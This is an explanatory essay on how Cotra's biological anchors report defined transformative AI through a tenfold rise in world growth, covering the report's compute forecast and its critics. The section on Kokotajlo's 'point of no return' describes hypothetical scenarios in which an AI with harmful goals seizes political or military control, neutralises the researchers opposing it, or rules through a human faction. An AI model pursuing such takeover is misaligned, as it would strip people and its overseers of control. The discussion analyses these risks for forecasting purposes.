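# How Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report defined transformative AI

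## The definition Open Philanthropy started from

The biological anchors report is a draft forecast of when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive. Ajeya Cotra released it in September 2020, when she was a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The report, which is over 200 pages long according to Epoch AI's guide *Grokking Bioanchors*, estimates how much computation it would take to train a TAI system and when someone could afford that much. To make the forecast, Cotra first had to define TAI.

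In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers for comments and warned that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". But Open Philanthropy had coined the term "transformative AI" four years earlier.

### Why a funder wanted a term about impact

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy was about to make risks from advanced AI a major priority, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, wrote two posts to explain the decision. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined the terms. A funder choosing among causes wants to know how many people each one affects and how deeply. Open Philanthropy also practised "hits-based giving", which accepts that many grants will fail for the sake of a few very large successes, so it made sense to ask about the highest imaginable impact as well as the likely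 one. In US policy, that question had led it to consider changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, Karnofsky asked whether progress could match the most significant developments in history. He thought most of the causes Open Philanthropy worked on could not have that much impact.

Karnofsky's definition leaves open whether an AI system has human-like consciousness or emotions, because that makes no difference to a ranking of causes by impact. It also leaves open how closely the system's abilities resemble a person's, whereas the existing terms all compared AI with humans. Nick Bostrom's "superintelligence" greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest; artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do any intellectual task a human can; and "high-level machine intelligence", a term from expert surveys, can carry out most human professions at least as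 well as a typical person. Karnofsky expected anything that met one of those descriptions to be transformative too, but he wanted a term that would also cover a system with a few very strong abilities and large gaps elsewhere. One example was AI that speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, by reading the scientific literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments, but remains poor at much else.

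Karnofsky included such systems for two reasons. Their benefits and risks might differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve a funder's attention. Also, if there are many routes to a transformation, some of which don't require AI to do most of what human brains do, it may come sooner than a forecast of human-level AI would suggest.

### Two definitions

Karnofsky's first definition, a rough one, is AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. In Karnofsky's view, both revolutions permanently changed the nature of civilisation, and both seem to have come largely from new technologies and ideas, the products of applied human intelligence. Because both happened within the last 10,000 years or so, Karnofsky thought it a mistake to dismiss a third such transition as unprecedented.

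Since that leaves a great deal to judgement, Karnofsky added a second definition. AI is transformative if it fits one or more of these descriptions:

- AI systems that can perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
- AI systems that can perform the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of total world wages, without human help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
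- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built on AI that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

Karnofsky included the condition about human help to distinguish these systems clearly from those that existed in 2016. He was not predicting that laboratories would run without people, and he thought scientists and machines together might well work faster than machines alone.

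Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. Suppose an AI system could do the tasks behind 60% of the world's jobs at the same cost as human workers, but governments everywhere banned it. It would satisfy the second definition, which depends only on what the system *can* do, and leave the world much as it was. Now suppose another system handled only part of a biologist's work but made human biologists so productive that their discoveries started a transition. It would satisfy the first definition but might fit none of the second definition's three descriptions, because it does not do the whole of a scientist's job and the resulting medicine need not involve AI. Karnofsky judged that anything meeting the second definition would "quite likely" meet the first. The second definition was meant to give people at some future date a practical way to judge whether TAI has arrived.

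The comparison with the industrial revolution became the standard short definition of TAI, but Karnofsky used the longer list when he estimated the probability of TAI in the same 2016 post.

### The 10% estimate and the year 2036

Karnofsky put the chance of TAI within 20 years at 10% or more and described that view as moderately robust. He was highly confident only that the most thorough investigation possible would lead to an estimate of 1% or more.

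Karnofsky had little evidence about when TAI would arrive, partly because the term was new. The most useful survey he could find had asked leading AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence. Their answers implied a 10% chance by 2024 using the median, or by 2034 using the mean. These dates are relevant to TAI only through the argument that high-level machine intelligence is mostly harder to achieve, so TAI should come no later. Karnofsky also suspected that the respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who had been listing the kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. The list did not look especially long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky acknowledged that the three were friends and not a representative sample, and he did not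 expect undocumented conversations to convince outsiders.

Open Philanthropy chose a 20-year window because it is a grant-maker, and philanthropy often takes a long time to have an effect, through the gradual growth of organisations and research fields. Karnofsky therefore argued in the companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that a philanthropist should treat something that might happen within 20 years as urgent. If the chance of transformative AI within that window had been negligible, Open Philanthropy would still have worked on AI, but with lower priority.

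Later forecasts kept using 2036, twenty years after 2016. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), by Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson, gave a central estimate of about 8% for AGI by the end of 2036, a year chosen "for concreteness and historical reasons". When Karnofsky later tabulated the available forecasts in *Where AI forecasting stands today*, on the blog Cold Takes, the entry for Cotra's report began with its probability for 2036, which was more than 10%. These figures are less comparable than the shared date suggests, because Davidson's AGI has to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Karnofsky's second definition requires much less.

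### How large a change

By 2019 Open Philanthropy had found that most people who encountered its definition misunderstood it. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher there, blamed this partly on the popularity of the phrase "fourth industrial revolution". The phrase sounds like Karnofsky's comparison but usually refers to a much smaller change, the next in a series that includes electrification and computing. Muehlhauser responded by charting six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history.

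The chart drew on an earlier personal project of Muehlhauser's, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, which assembled estimates of six measures from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE: life expectancy at birth, economic output per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, the energy each person uses in food, fuel and materials, the capacity to make war (a stand-in for technological power in general), and the share of people living in democracies. The trends in all six change sharply after the industrial revolution. Average life expectancy had varied by perhaps five years before then, and its peak since is about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. Output per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about $90 and $200 from ancient times to 1800, then reached $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. The Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars hardly register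 next to changes of that size.

The figures for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of East and West, and Muehlhauser found no long-run measure of people's happiness or their trust in each other. He also assumed for convenience that the industrial revolution caused the bend, and called that assumption "quite plausibly wrong". These limits don't weaken the point about magnitude much. However, the chart leaves out the agricultural revolution because most of it happened before recorded history, so it shows the scale of only one of the two events in Karnofsky's comparison.

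In a footnote to the 2019 post, Muehlhauser explained that Open Philanthropy saw a decent chance that developments in AI would more or less "lock in" an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution within the next few decades, though it did not necessarily expect the impact to have *happened* by then. He compared this to 1810, when the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may already have been essentially guaranteed although most of them lay ahead. By his figures, world output per person was still close to its ancient range around 1810. A lock-in date is therefore difficult to forecast and confirm, because lock-in may not show in the statistics for decades and people at the time could reasonably disagree about whether it had occurred.

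Writers outside Open Philanthropy used the term even more loosely. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found that some used it for changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolutions. Others meant the effect of a single general purpose technology, the economists' term for an invention such as electricity that spreads through the whole economy and prompts further inventions. Still others implied that the AI of 2019 was already transformative.

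They addressed this by grading the changes. Radically transformative AI would have effects comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and plain transformative AI would have effects comparable to those of electricity, nuclear power or the internal combustion engine. They then divided the plain kind into deep changes across most of society, such as the use of learning algorithms in a wide range of sectors, and deep changes in one important domain, such as drone swarms in warfare. This makes three grades in practice, and Karnofsky, and later Cotra, used "TAI" for the top one.

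All the grades require the change to be irreversible, which is close to Muehlhauser's idea of lock-in. But a small change can be irreversible too, as with the QWERTY keyboard. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore also considered how many areas of life a change reaches, how basic those areas are, and how large and sudden the change is. Nuclear weapons suddenly and permanently changed war between great powers, but they affected far less of ordinary life than electricity did.

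### What a forecaster still lacked

Writers can use the grades to choose which word to use, but the grades rest on historical analogy, as Karnofsky's first definition does. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone called the broad definitions "insufficient for foresight and forecasting contexts". They credited Karnofsky with being more specific than most, but still found it far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to bring about change comparable to the industrial revolution. A forecaster needed a quantity to measure and a threshold at which AI would count as transformative, but Muehlhauser's chart showed six quantities without giving a threshold for any of them.

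Cotra settled on gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Its growth rate is the percentage it rises each year, after correcting for inflation. The doubling time is how long GWP takes to double at a steady growth rate. For a rate *g* it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), so an economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years and one growing at 30% doubles in about 2.6 years.

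In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) puts present growth at roughly 3% a year and cites necessarily rough long-run estimates for earlier periods. By these estimates, growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. At those rates, the economy doubles in about 2,300 years, 230 years and 23 years respectively.

Cotra set the threshold for TAI as economic growth about ten times faster than today's. "Comparable to the industrial revolution" could also be read as a matter of how rich people become. Output per person rose more than thirtyfold between 1800 and 2000, so the threshold could have been another thirtyfold rise. But at 2% a year, which Davidson gives as the pace in the most advanced economies since 1900, output per person rises that much in about 170 years. A test based on the level of output would therefore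 eventually count ordinary progress as transformative, which a test based on the growth rate avoids.

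## Cotra's definition and the case for it

The forecasting researcher Daniel Kokotajlo quotes Cotra's full definition in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. TAI is software that brings about "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming that people use it "everywhere that it would be economically profitable". To get from this definition to a date, Cotra considered one trained model that would have this effect when many copies of it were at work. She used the date when someone could afford to train that model as a stand-in for the arrival of TAI.

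### The growth threshold

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Cotra expressed the threshold in doubling times. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, and TAI would make it double every two and a half years. Davidson paraphrases the threshold as growth of roughly 20–30% a year. The table converts between doubling times and annual growth rates.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size of the economy after ten years |
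|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 25 years | 1.3 times today's |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6 times today's |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times today's |
| 32% | 2.5 years | 16 times today's |

Because growth compounds, doubling every 2.5 years requires growth of 32% a year, a little more than ten times 2.8%. The bottom of Davidson's range, 20% a year, is a weaker test. It is only about seven times the present rate, and after a decade it leaves the economy less than half as large as 30% growth would. The difference would matter to anyone deciding whether TAI had arrived, but it hardly affects Cotra's forecast, because her estimates of the computation required span many orders of magnitude.

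A tenfold rise in growth is a reasonable way to quantify "comparable to the industrial revolution", although the previous tenfold rise took five centuries, according to the long-run estimates Davidson cites.

Cotra defined transformative AI by its impact largely for the reasons Karnofsky had given in 2016, and like him, she considered it slightly broader than AGI. She told Filan that the definition also avoids an argument about whether AI will be a single program or a collection of technologies that spreads the way the industrial revolution did.

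Filan objected that a definition that doesn't specify what the program does could leave forecasters unsure what to forecast. Cotra agreed that this was a drawback and said that Open Philanthropy used more specific pictures when thinking about strategy.

### The deployment assumption

Useful technology can take years to spread, and governments can ban it. The deployment assumption sets those obstacles aside, so whether software counts as TAI depends on how fast the economy would grow if people used it wherever it was profitable. TAI could therefore exist while measured growth was still 3%. The banned AI system in Karnofsky's example would qualify if using it wherever it was profitable would make growth ten times faster.

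This makes the definition a claim about what the software could do, which suits a technology forecast because the forecaster does not also have to predict regulation or the habits of firms. The disadvantage is that growth statistics can't confirm that TAI has arrived until people have deployed it. Before then, someone has to estimate how much growth it would cause.

Davidson's paraphrase defines TAI as AI that "drives" GWP to grow at 20–30% a year, which leaves the condition out. By that wording, the banned system would not count until governments lifted the ban and growth rose. The two versions could give dates many years apart for the same technology. Cotra also left the condition out when she summarised the definition for Filan, so a reader who knows only the short version could easily mistake it for a forecast of economic statistics. In a footnote to the full definition, she acknowledged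 that AI could be transformative without making GDP grow in this way.

### One model, many copies

The definition allows for TAI that consists of many programs, but Cotra's forecast is about a single transformative model. She described it to Filan as one trained machine-learning model, as OpenAI's language model GPT-3 is, but general enough to cause the transition when people run copies of it everywhere. It need not be a full AGI. Cotra did not claim that TAI would definitely take this form, but chose it because it was concrete enough to yield a median date.

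Epoch AI adds that developers were already producing the leading AI systems by training one large model. This is also an unusually brute-force method, so the date when it could first produce TAI can serve as a "soft upper bound" on when TAI arrives by any method.

To judge how capable the model has to be, Cotra imagined a virtual human, which could do whatever a person can do in a remote job, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She believed that a virtual human would be sufficient for TAI if someone trained one today. It is not quite necessary, because a developer is unlikely to produce exactly the human mix of abilities, and a system with a different mix might transform the economy even if it were somewhat less capable overall. But she thought a system much less capable than a person in many respects would not be enough.

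### From the definition to an amount of computation

If a virtual human is roughly what TAI requires, the human brain's computing power is a rough guide to how much computation the model has to perform as it runs. Cotra relied on a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith to estimate that power. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP, which gives a central estimate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Neurons might also do computation of their own, but synapses outnumber them by about a thousand to one, so each neuron would have to do over a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to account for most of the total. Cotra acknowledged that many people find this argument too simple for such a complicated organ.

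She then divided her estimate by ten, because a transformative model can be somewhat less powerful and less general than a brain, and multiplied it by about a hundred, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. An eye, for example, has many more effective megapixels than a camera and takes less energy to make. The result is about 10¹⁶ FLOP per *subjective second*, which is the time a model takes to process as much information as a person does in one second.

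The cost of training depends on how much experience the model needs as well. In the draft report itself, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), the calculation is:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *N*

*F* is the model's FLOP per subjective second. *H* is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model acts before feedback shows how well it did. *N* is the number of episodes of that length it needs, which rises with the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately. A program that learns the video game StarCraft might get it at the end of a ten-minute game. In evolution, feedback takes years because it depends on whether an animal reproduces.

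The growth rate does not appear in this formula, but it affects the answer through Cotra's judgement of how capable the model must be. That judgement influences *F* and, much more strongly, *H*.

Cotra estimated that models trained with short horizons, of a few minutes or less, could automate more than 5% of the economically valuable work people do, or make it much more efficient. To automate customer service calls, for instance, developers could train a language model on text from the internet, train it further on transcripts of calls, and then improve it using ratings from customers or supervisors. Much of what the model has to learn is how to produce sensible English, which can be judged from a few words. Cotra expected similar methods to work for routine coding, scheduling, copy-editing and repetitive factory jobs.

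Such models could be worth a great deal of money and still fall far short of the growth threshold. If someone had trained a transformative model in 2020, the economy would have had to double by about 2024. Cotra saw two ways for one model to achieve that:

- It could automate so many kinds of job that large parts of the economy would switch almost immediately to a pace closer to that of AI workers, who think faster than people.
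- It could act as an automated scientist and engineer, and speed up research so much that another technology capable of raising growth tenfold, such as atomically precise manufacturing or whole brain emulation, would be ready within a couple of years. Research would have to speed up by much more than ten times, because the new technology would need to be developed and deployed before growth could rise.

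Both require a model that can learn unfamiliar things about as efficiently as a person. A substitute for almost any worker has to pick up new skills on the job, and an automated scientist has to master a field with little help, since human researchers could not keep up with it. The models of 2020 learned far less efficiently. GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, but was still much less useful than a person in virtually all language-based jobs.

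Cotra doubted that researchers could hand-write a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's. She thought it more likely that training would have to discover one, as evolution had. Evolution selected animals for their ability to learn, and each generation lasted months or years, so she took a horizon of that length as the "naive" default for a transformative model.

Cotra was far from sure of it and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Human ratings might stand in for results that take years to appear, researchers might build long chains of reasoning out of short steps, and skills a model learns on short tasks might carry over to long ones. So she divided her probability among three ranges of horizon length.

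| Effective horizon | Range in subjective time | Median training requirement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long | up to 32 years, with a median of about 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |

The remaining 35% covers three other comparisons with biology and the possibility that all six estimates are too low.

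Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same biological comparisons with a somewhat different definition of TAI, because the forecast depends mostly on those comparisons. That is plausible for a definition requiring, say, a fivefold acceleration, since nothing in the calculation distinguishes fivefold from tenfold. It is less plausible for a definition that includes any AI of great economic value, because Cotra's argument for long horizons depends on the model being able to learn almost any job or science, and the median requirement for a long horizon is ten million times the one for a short horizon.

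The definition also gave Cotra a reason to discount very low estimates of the compute needed for training. A model that could raise world economic growth from 3% to 30% would be extraordinarily valuable, so if one cost $1 million to train, some company would probably have trained it already. DeepMind spent around $1 million training its StarCraft program AlphaStar, which used 10²³ FLOP. Cotra set the probability to about zero for anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced it for amounts between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

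### When someone could afford it

Cotra turned these requirements into dates by projecting how much computation a developer could buy and how efficiently it could be used. In Epoch AI's summary, she assumes that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms halve the amount needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

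The resulting date could be too late. Developers might combine several specialised models, perhaps with some hand-written code, and transform the economy before anyone could train a single model to do it alone. The date could also be too early, because a developer with enough computation might still lack the data or simulated environments needed to train the model.

Filan suggested that the proxy might also give too early a date, because a developer who can afford the computation still has to wait for the training run to finish. Cotra suspected that the wait would often be manageable, because a model can learn from many examples in parallel, but she was less sure about the longest horizons. Overall, she thought the error from using this proxy was considerable but smaller than the uncertainty within the model, where the estimates of training computation span about 22 orders of magnitude.

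### The 2020 forecast and what became of it

Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the results as a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The 2100 figure partly reflects a simplifying assumption. Cotra gave a 10% probability that training would take more computation than any of her six estimates, and assumed that in that case TAI would not arrive this century. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gives the 2020 forecast in rounder numbers, with a median of about 2050 and roughly a 15% chance by 2036.

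By 2026 Alexander no longer considered a date in the 2050s plausible. Most of the forecasts he described in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and in 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040. Alexander traced the error to the growth of *effective compute*, the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but according to data from Epoch AI it grew about 10.7-fold.

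Cotra's projections of spending and prices were fairly close. Her largest error was in algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200% a year. She had relied mainly on one study of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. When she released the draft, she warned that she had concentrated on the structure of the framework and that the numbers were "very much in flux".

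Cotra's choice to forecast transformative AI added to her error. In the AlexNet study, the computation required halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress partly because nobody had yet trained a transformative model. Researchers therefore could not work directly on reducing the computation needed to train one, and any gains would have to come from work on other systems, such as language models. Without that adjustment, her estimate would have been closer, though still well below 200%.

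In a 2025 evaluation, John Crox put the corrected growth rates from Epoch AI into Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. Davidson's model allows for AI that speeds up its own development. The corrected rates moved its forecast from a median of 2043 to about 2030.

Alexander also argued that the short-horizon estimate must be wrong, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not AGI. His evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures how long people take to do the tasks AI can complete. Cotra's horizon is instead the time a model acts during training before it gets feedback. She had allowed for the possibility that a model trained on short tasks would learn to do long ones, so METR's results do not rule out the short-horizon estimate.

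In his retrospective, Alexander treats the forecast as a date for AGI and does not discuss the growth threshold. The corrections he describes concern how fast effective compute grew. They bring forward the date when a developer can afford the training run Cotra had in mind, but they are not evidence that the resulting model would make the world economy double every two and a half years.

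## The case that growth is the wrong measure

A forecast of TAI is supposed to show how long people have to prepare for it. Growth is a good basis for that forecast if AI becomes able to raise growth tenfold at about the time it becomes dangerous. In December 2020, three months after Cotra released the draft report, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that the two could happen years apart. He called world GDP an overrated measure, although he thought Cotra's definition was much better than one prominent alternative, the first year in which the world economy doubles.

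### The point of no return

Kokotajlo thought the date that matters is the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce risk from AI. That could be the day an AI system with harmful goals builds swarms of tiny robots. He thought it would probably come earlier, when a developer deploys the system or finishes training it, or even years before that if less advanced AI has already changed the course of events for the worse. He also expected people to lose influence gradually rather than on a single day.

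Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and faster growth. Kokotajlo considered other developments that might speed up the world economy, such as space mining, fusion power or 3D printing, and thought any of them unlikely to do so within about twenty years. Growth would therefore rise some time after AI acquired one set of abilities, and the point of no return would come some time after it acquired another. For the dates to coincide, the two sets of abilities would have to be closely related and the two delays similar. Kokotajlo put the burden of proof on anyone who expected both conditions to hold.

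Growth would not be a much better guide even if AI's important skills were closely related and arrived together. AI could then go quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything well and cheaply. Growth would accelerate shortly after the point of no return, too late to serve as a warning.

Kokotajlo described his view as a strong opinion, lightly held. He accepted that the point of no return might come when growth accelerates, or years later, and argued that this uncertainty is a reason not to use one date as a proxy for the other.

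Cotra doubted that there would be a point of no return. In a footnote to her 2022 update, she wrote that someone could easily argue it had already passed, for instance because research on making AI safe began too late. She expected changing course to become steadily harder, though some drastic options, such as shutting down every data centre, would still be available very late. If she is right, the point of no return is even harder to date than a tenfold rise in growth.

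### Three scenarios and the deployment assumption

Kokotajlo listed many ways the point of no return could come first. Three of them are especially good tests of the deployment assumption.

In one scenario, AI takes political or military control before the economy changes. The skills for taking control might be easier to develop than those for speeding up a whole economy, or the AI might have both but use the political ones sooner. Speeding up an economy takes time, because people or machines have to design and test new products, build factories and compete with established firms. Taking control can be faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system might not need to govern. Kokotajlo thought it would be enough to neutralise its opponents, who in 2020 were a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. If the system was dangerous because a safety method had failed, it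 could side with the many respected people who already believed the method had worked.

The deployment assumption partly answers the objection that the economy may adopt AI slowly, because software that could raise growth tenfold counts as TAI before most firms have adopted it. Kokotajlo imagined adoption taking so long that annual growth jumps from 3% to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between. Anyone waiting for the statistics to reach Cotra's threshold would then get no warning, but her definition could date TAI to several years earlier, when developers invented the technology. The assumption doesn't answer the objection about skills, because a system that is brilliant at politics and mediocre at most other work would not raise growth tenfold however widely people used it.

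A second possibility is that rival superpowers enter a kind of cold war and keep most of the best AI research off the market. The technology could accelerate growth, but it doesn't because governments are hoarding it. Cotra's definition handles this case fairly well, since a hoarded system counts as TAI as soon as it exists. But outsiders would not know about the system, so they could not confirm a forecast even if it was correct.

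The deployment assumption doesn't solve the problem if the first dangerous AI is too expensive for wide use. New abilities tend to appear first in expensive systems and become cheaper later. An AI system has to be cheaper than human workers before it can take over many of their jobs, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one very capable AI adviser, which could become the real power behind the faction. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, a human-level system costs $10,000 per hour of subjective thought and is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Few people could use such systems profitably, so even if all of them did, growth would stay well below the threshold.

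Cotra's figures suggest that a system costing $10,000 an hour is unlikely, at least for the kind of model she had in mind. That model performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, and her report assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so an hour of the model's thought would have cost about $360. In 2022 she concluded that a dollar had really bought nearly ten times as much computation, which brings the cost below $40. She also expected prices to keep falling before anyone could afford the training run. A system that cost $10,000 an hour would need far more computation to run than she expected, which is possible because her estimate of the brain's computing power is very uncertain.

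Kokotajlo's argument is therefore stronger against measured growth than against Cotra's full definition. It still applies to the full definition if AI can seize power without being able to affordably do most of the work that makes an economy grow.

### Europe before the industrial revolution

Kokotajlo also offered a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. Their ships dominated the oceans, and they had ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Much of the rest of the world could by then do little to prevent European dominance, although in the year 1000 it had been unclear which culture, if any, would dominate. Yet world output in 1700 still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. By the usual account, the industrial revolution began around 1760, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850.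 Kokotajlo reasoned that if AI resembles the industrial revolution but moves faster, events as important as the colonial conquests could happen before growth noticeably accelerates.

A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by 1700, citing population figures. These are a rough guide to output in that period because output per person changed little.

| Period | UK population growth per year | World population growth per year |
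|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.41% |

Even the first British rate was fast by earlier standards. A population growing at 0.14% a year doubles in about 500 years and would multiply more than 4,000-fold in 6,000 years. Standard estimates put the actual increase over the 6,000 years before 1000 CE closer to fiftyfold.

Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth would probably accelerate there first. But he still thought the point of no return had come before the change in growth was visible. In his figures, world output grew by 0.12% a year between 1600 and 1650 and by 0.40% a year between 1650 and 1700, so an observer could not have recognised a new pattern until around 1700, when European dominance was already settled.

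In modern terms, the commenter wrote, US output would double in 15 years and then again in seven. Life would become obviously strange during the second doubling, but people would agree that growth had entered a new phase only at the end of it. The commenter did not find that surprising and suspected that little disagreement remained. Kokotajlo concluded that the industrial revolution gave less support than he had thought to scenarios with a large gap between growth and the point of no return, though he still found them plausible.

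The precedent is also weaker because different technologies produced the two effects. Ships, navigation and weapons helped build the empires, and steam power and factories raised growth later. Kokotajlo himself wondered whether computers and the internet might be like the ships, and AI like the steam engine. The precedent shows that power can shift long before growth does, but it is little evidence of which would come first when a single technology could cause both.

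### Vinding's objections and Karnofsky's reply

The writer Magnus Vinding made a different criticism of the definition in a comment on a series of posts by Karnofsky. Vinding questioned what its words mean and whether anyone could check a forecast that uses them.

Vinding began with what he called a relatively minor point, that growth usually has many causes. If growth rose tenfold while software's share of the economy stayed about the same, software might be essential to the acceleration, along with several other things, and it would be unclear whether software had "caused" the change. Kokotajlo doubted that anything but AI could raise growth soon, which makes this less of a problem for near-term forecasts. It would matter more if AI, robotics and new energy sources advanced together.

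Vinding thought it a more serious problem that AI could transform the world while growth stayed the same or fell. If the economy grew by only 1% a year for another 150 years, it would reach about four and a half times its present size. Over that time, software could still change which values guide society and lock them in, as surely as it could in a faster transition. The software might never be capable of accelerating growth tenfold, so this case would fall outside the definition even with the deployment assumption. The slower transition would be just as transformative, though it might be less urgent for a funder because people would have much longer to respond.

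Vinding's third objection concerns the original comparison with the industrial revolution. By some definitions, that revolution lasted from about 1760 to 1840, when the world economy almost tripled. Between 1940 and 2020 it grew about thirtyfold. In the later period, the Soviet Union also fell, China rose, and new international institutions such as the United Nations appeared. Vinding suggested that existing software may already have brought about a change as large as the industrial revolution.

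This is a good objection to the loose comparison, but it also helps explain why Cotra chose a growth rate. Tripling in 80 years means growth of about 1.4% a year, and growing thirtyfold means about 4.3%, so the later rate is only about three times the earlier one. Existing software has not made the world economy grow ten times faster. Vinding's dates also leave out most of the industrial revolution's effects, since output per person rose mainly after 1840.

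Karnofsky replied that he agreed "transformative AI" was vague and would not give the term to "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. But he thought it referred to something important, and he had not seen a better way to describe it. He liked the definition in Cotra's report, including her footnote allowing for AI that is transformative without making GDP grow as described.

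Vinding was not satisfied. He asked why, if the concept does not suit clearly resolvable forecasts, it would suit an estimate of the year TAI will arrive. He thought Karnofsky should acknowledge the problem from the outset when giving figures such as a chance of more than 10% within 15 years.

Vinding is right that settling a bet on Cotra's definition would require agreeing on how much growth a system would cause under conditions that may never occur. But people can check parts of her forecast, such as the projected growth of effective compute, without agreeing on what counts as TAI.

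The footnote that Karnofsky cited addresses a real gap between Cotra's threshold and the three routes he described in 2016. AI that does most of the world's paid work for what human labour costs fits the threshold well, because it adds directly to output. AI scientists fit it if the technology they develop raises growth. Surveillance and autonomous weapons fit it worst. They could determine who governs, and for how long, without raising world output, and a war or a repressive government could reduce growth. Using these systems more widely would not help them meet the threshold. Cotra's footnote allows for them, but her calculation starts from a model comparable to a virtual human. If surveillance or weapons need less capable AI, they could transform the world before the date she forecast.

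### Targets defined by what AI can do

One alternative is to forecast an ability and treat its effect on growth separately. In 2021 Karnofsky introduced PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement"), meaning AI systems that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological progress. PASTA resembles the first of his 2016 routes, but it does not require waiting to see whether a particular invention changes civilisation.

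Vinding objected that this definition leaves open how large the speed-up has to be. He thought research could become fully automated so gradually that growth stayed close to today's rates. He suggested that scientists of the past might say computers and other machines already do most of the work they did, including calculations, illustrations and simulations, and that going from 90% to 99% automation could take years at a familiar, steady pace. Karnofsky answered that some degree of automation would make progress dramatically faster than ever before, because AI could help produce better AI in a feedback loop. He acknowledged that this was neither self-evident nor tightly proven.

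In her 2022 update, Cotra no longer thought that a transformative model had to do nearly everything a virtual human could. It would be enough for the model to automate most of the tasks in machine-learning research and engineering, so that AI progress became many times faster. The resulting AI could then automate the rest of science. For example, if human researchers needed ten years to build an AI scientist, a model that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year.

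Cotra called this a lower bar for TAI, and it reduced her estimates of model size and horizon length. One field is easier to automate than all of them, and AI research is well suited to training on short tasks. Code is plentiful and shows much of the reasoning behind a program, whereas a biology paper omits much of the thinking and experimentation behind it. Cotra had expected long horizons mainly because she thought models would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, but the first transformative models might not need to.

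The update that moved her median to about 2040 also raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from roughly 15% to 35%. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, with the lower bar first. Others included cheaper computation than she had assumed and the continued success of larger models. She credited the change in the bar to discussions with the researchers Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, among others, and did not present it as a concession to critics of the growth threshold. The change adds one step to the 2020 report's argument about an automated scientist, because an automated AI researcher could now qualify as TAI by quickly producing that scientist.

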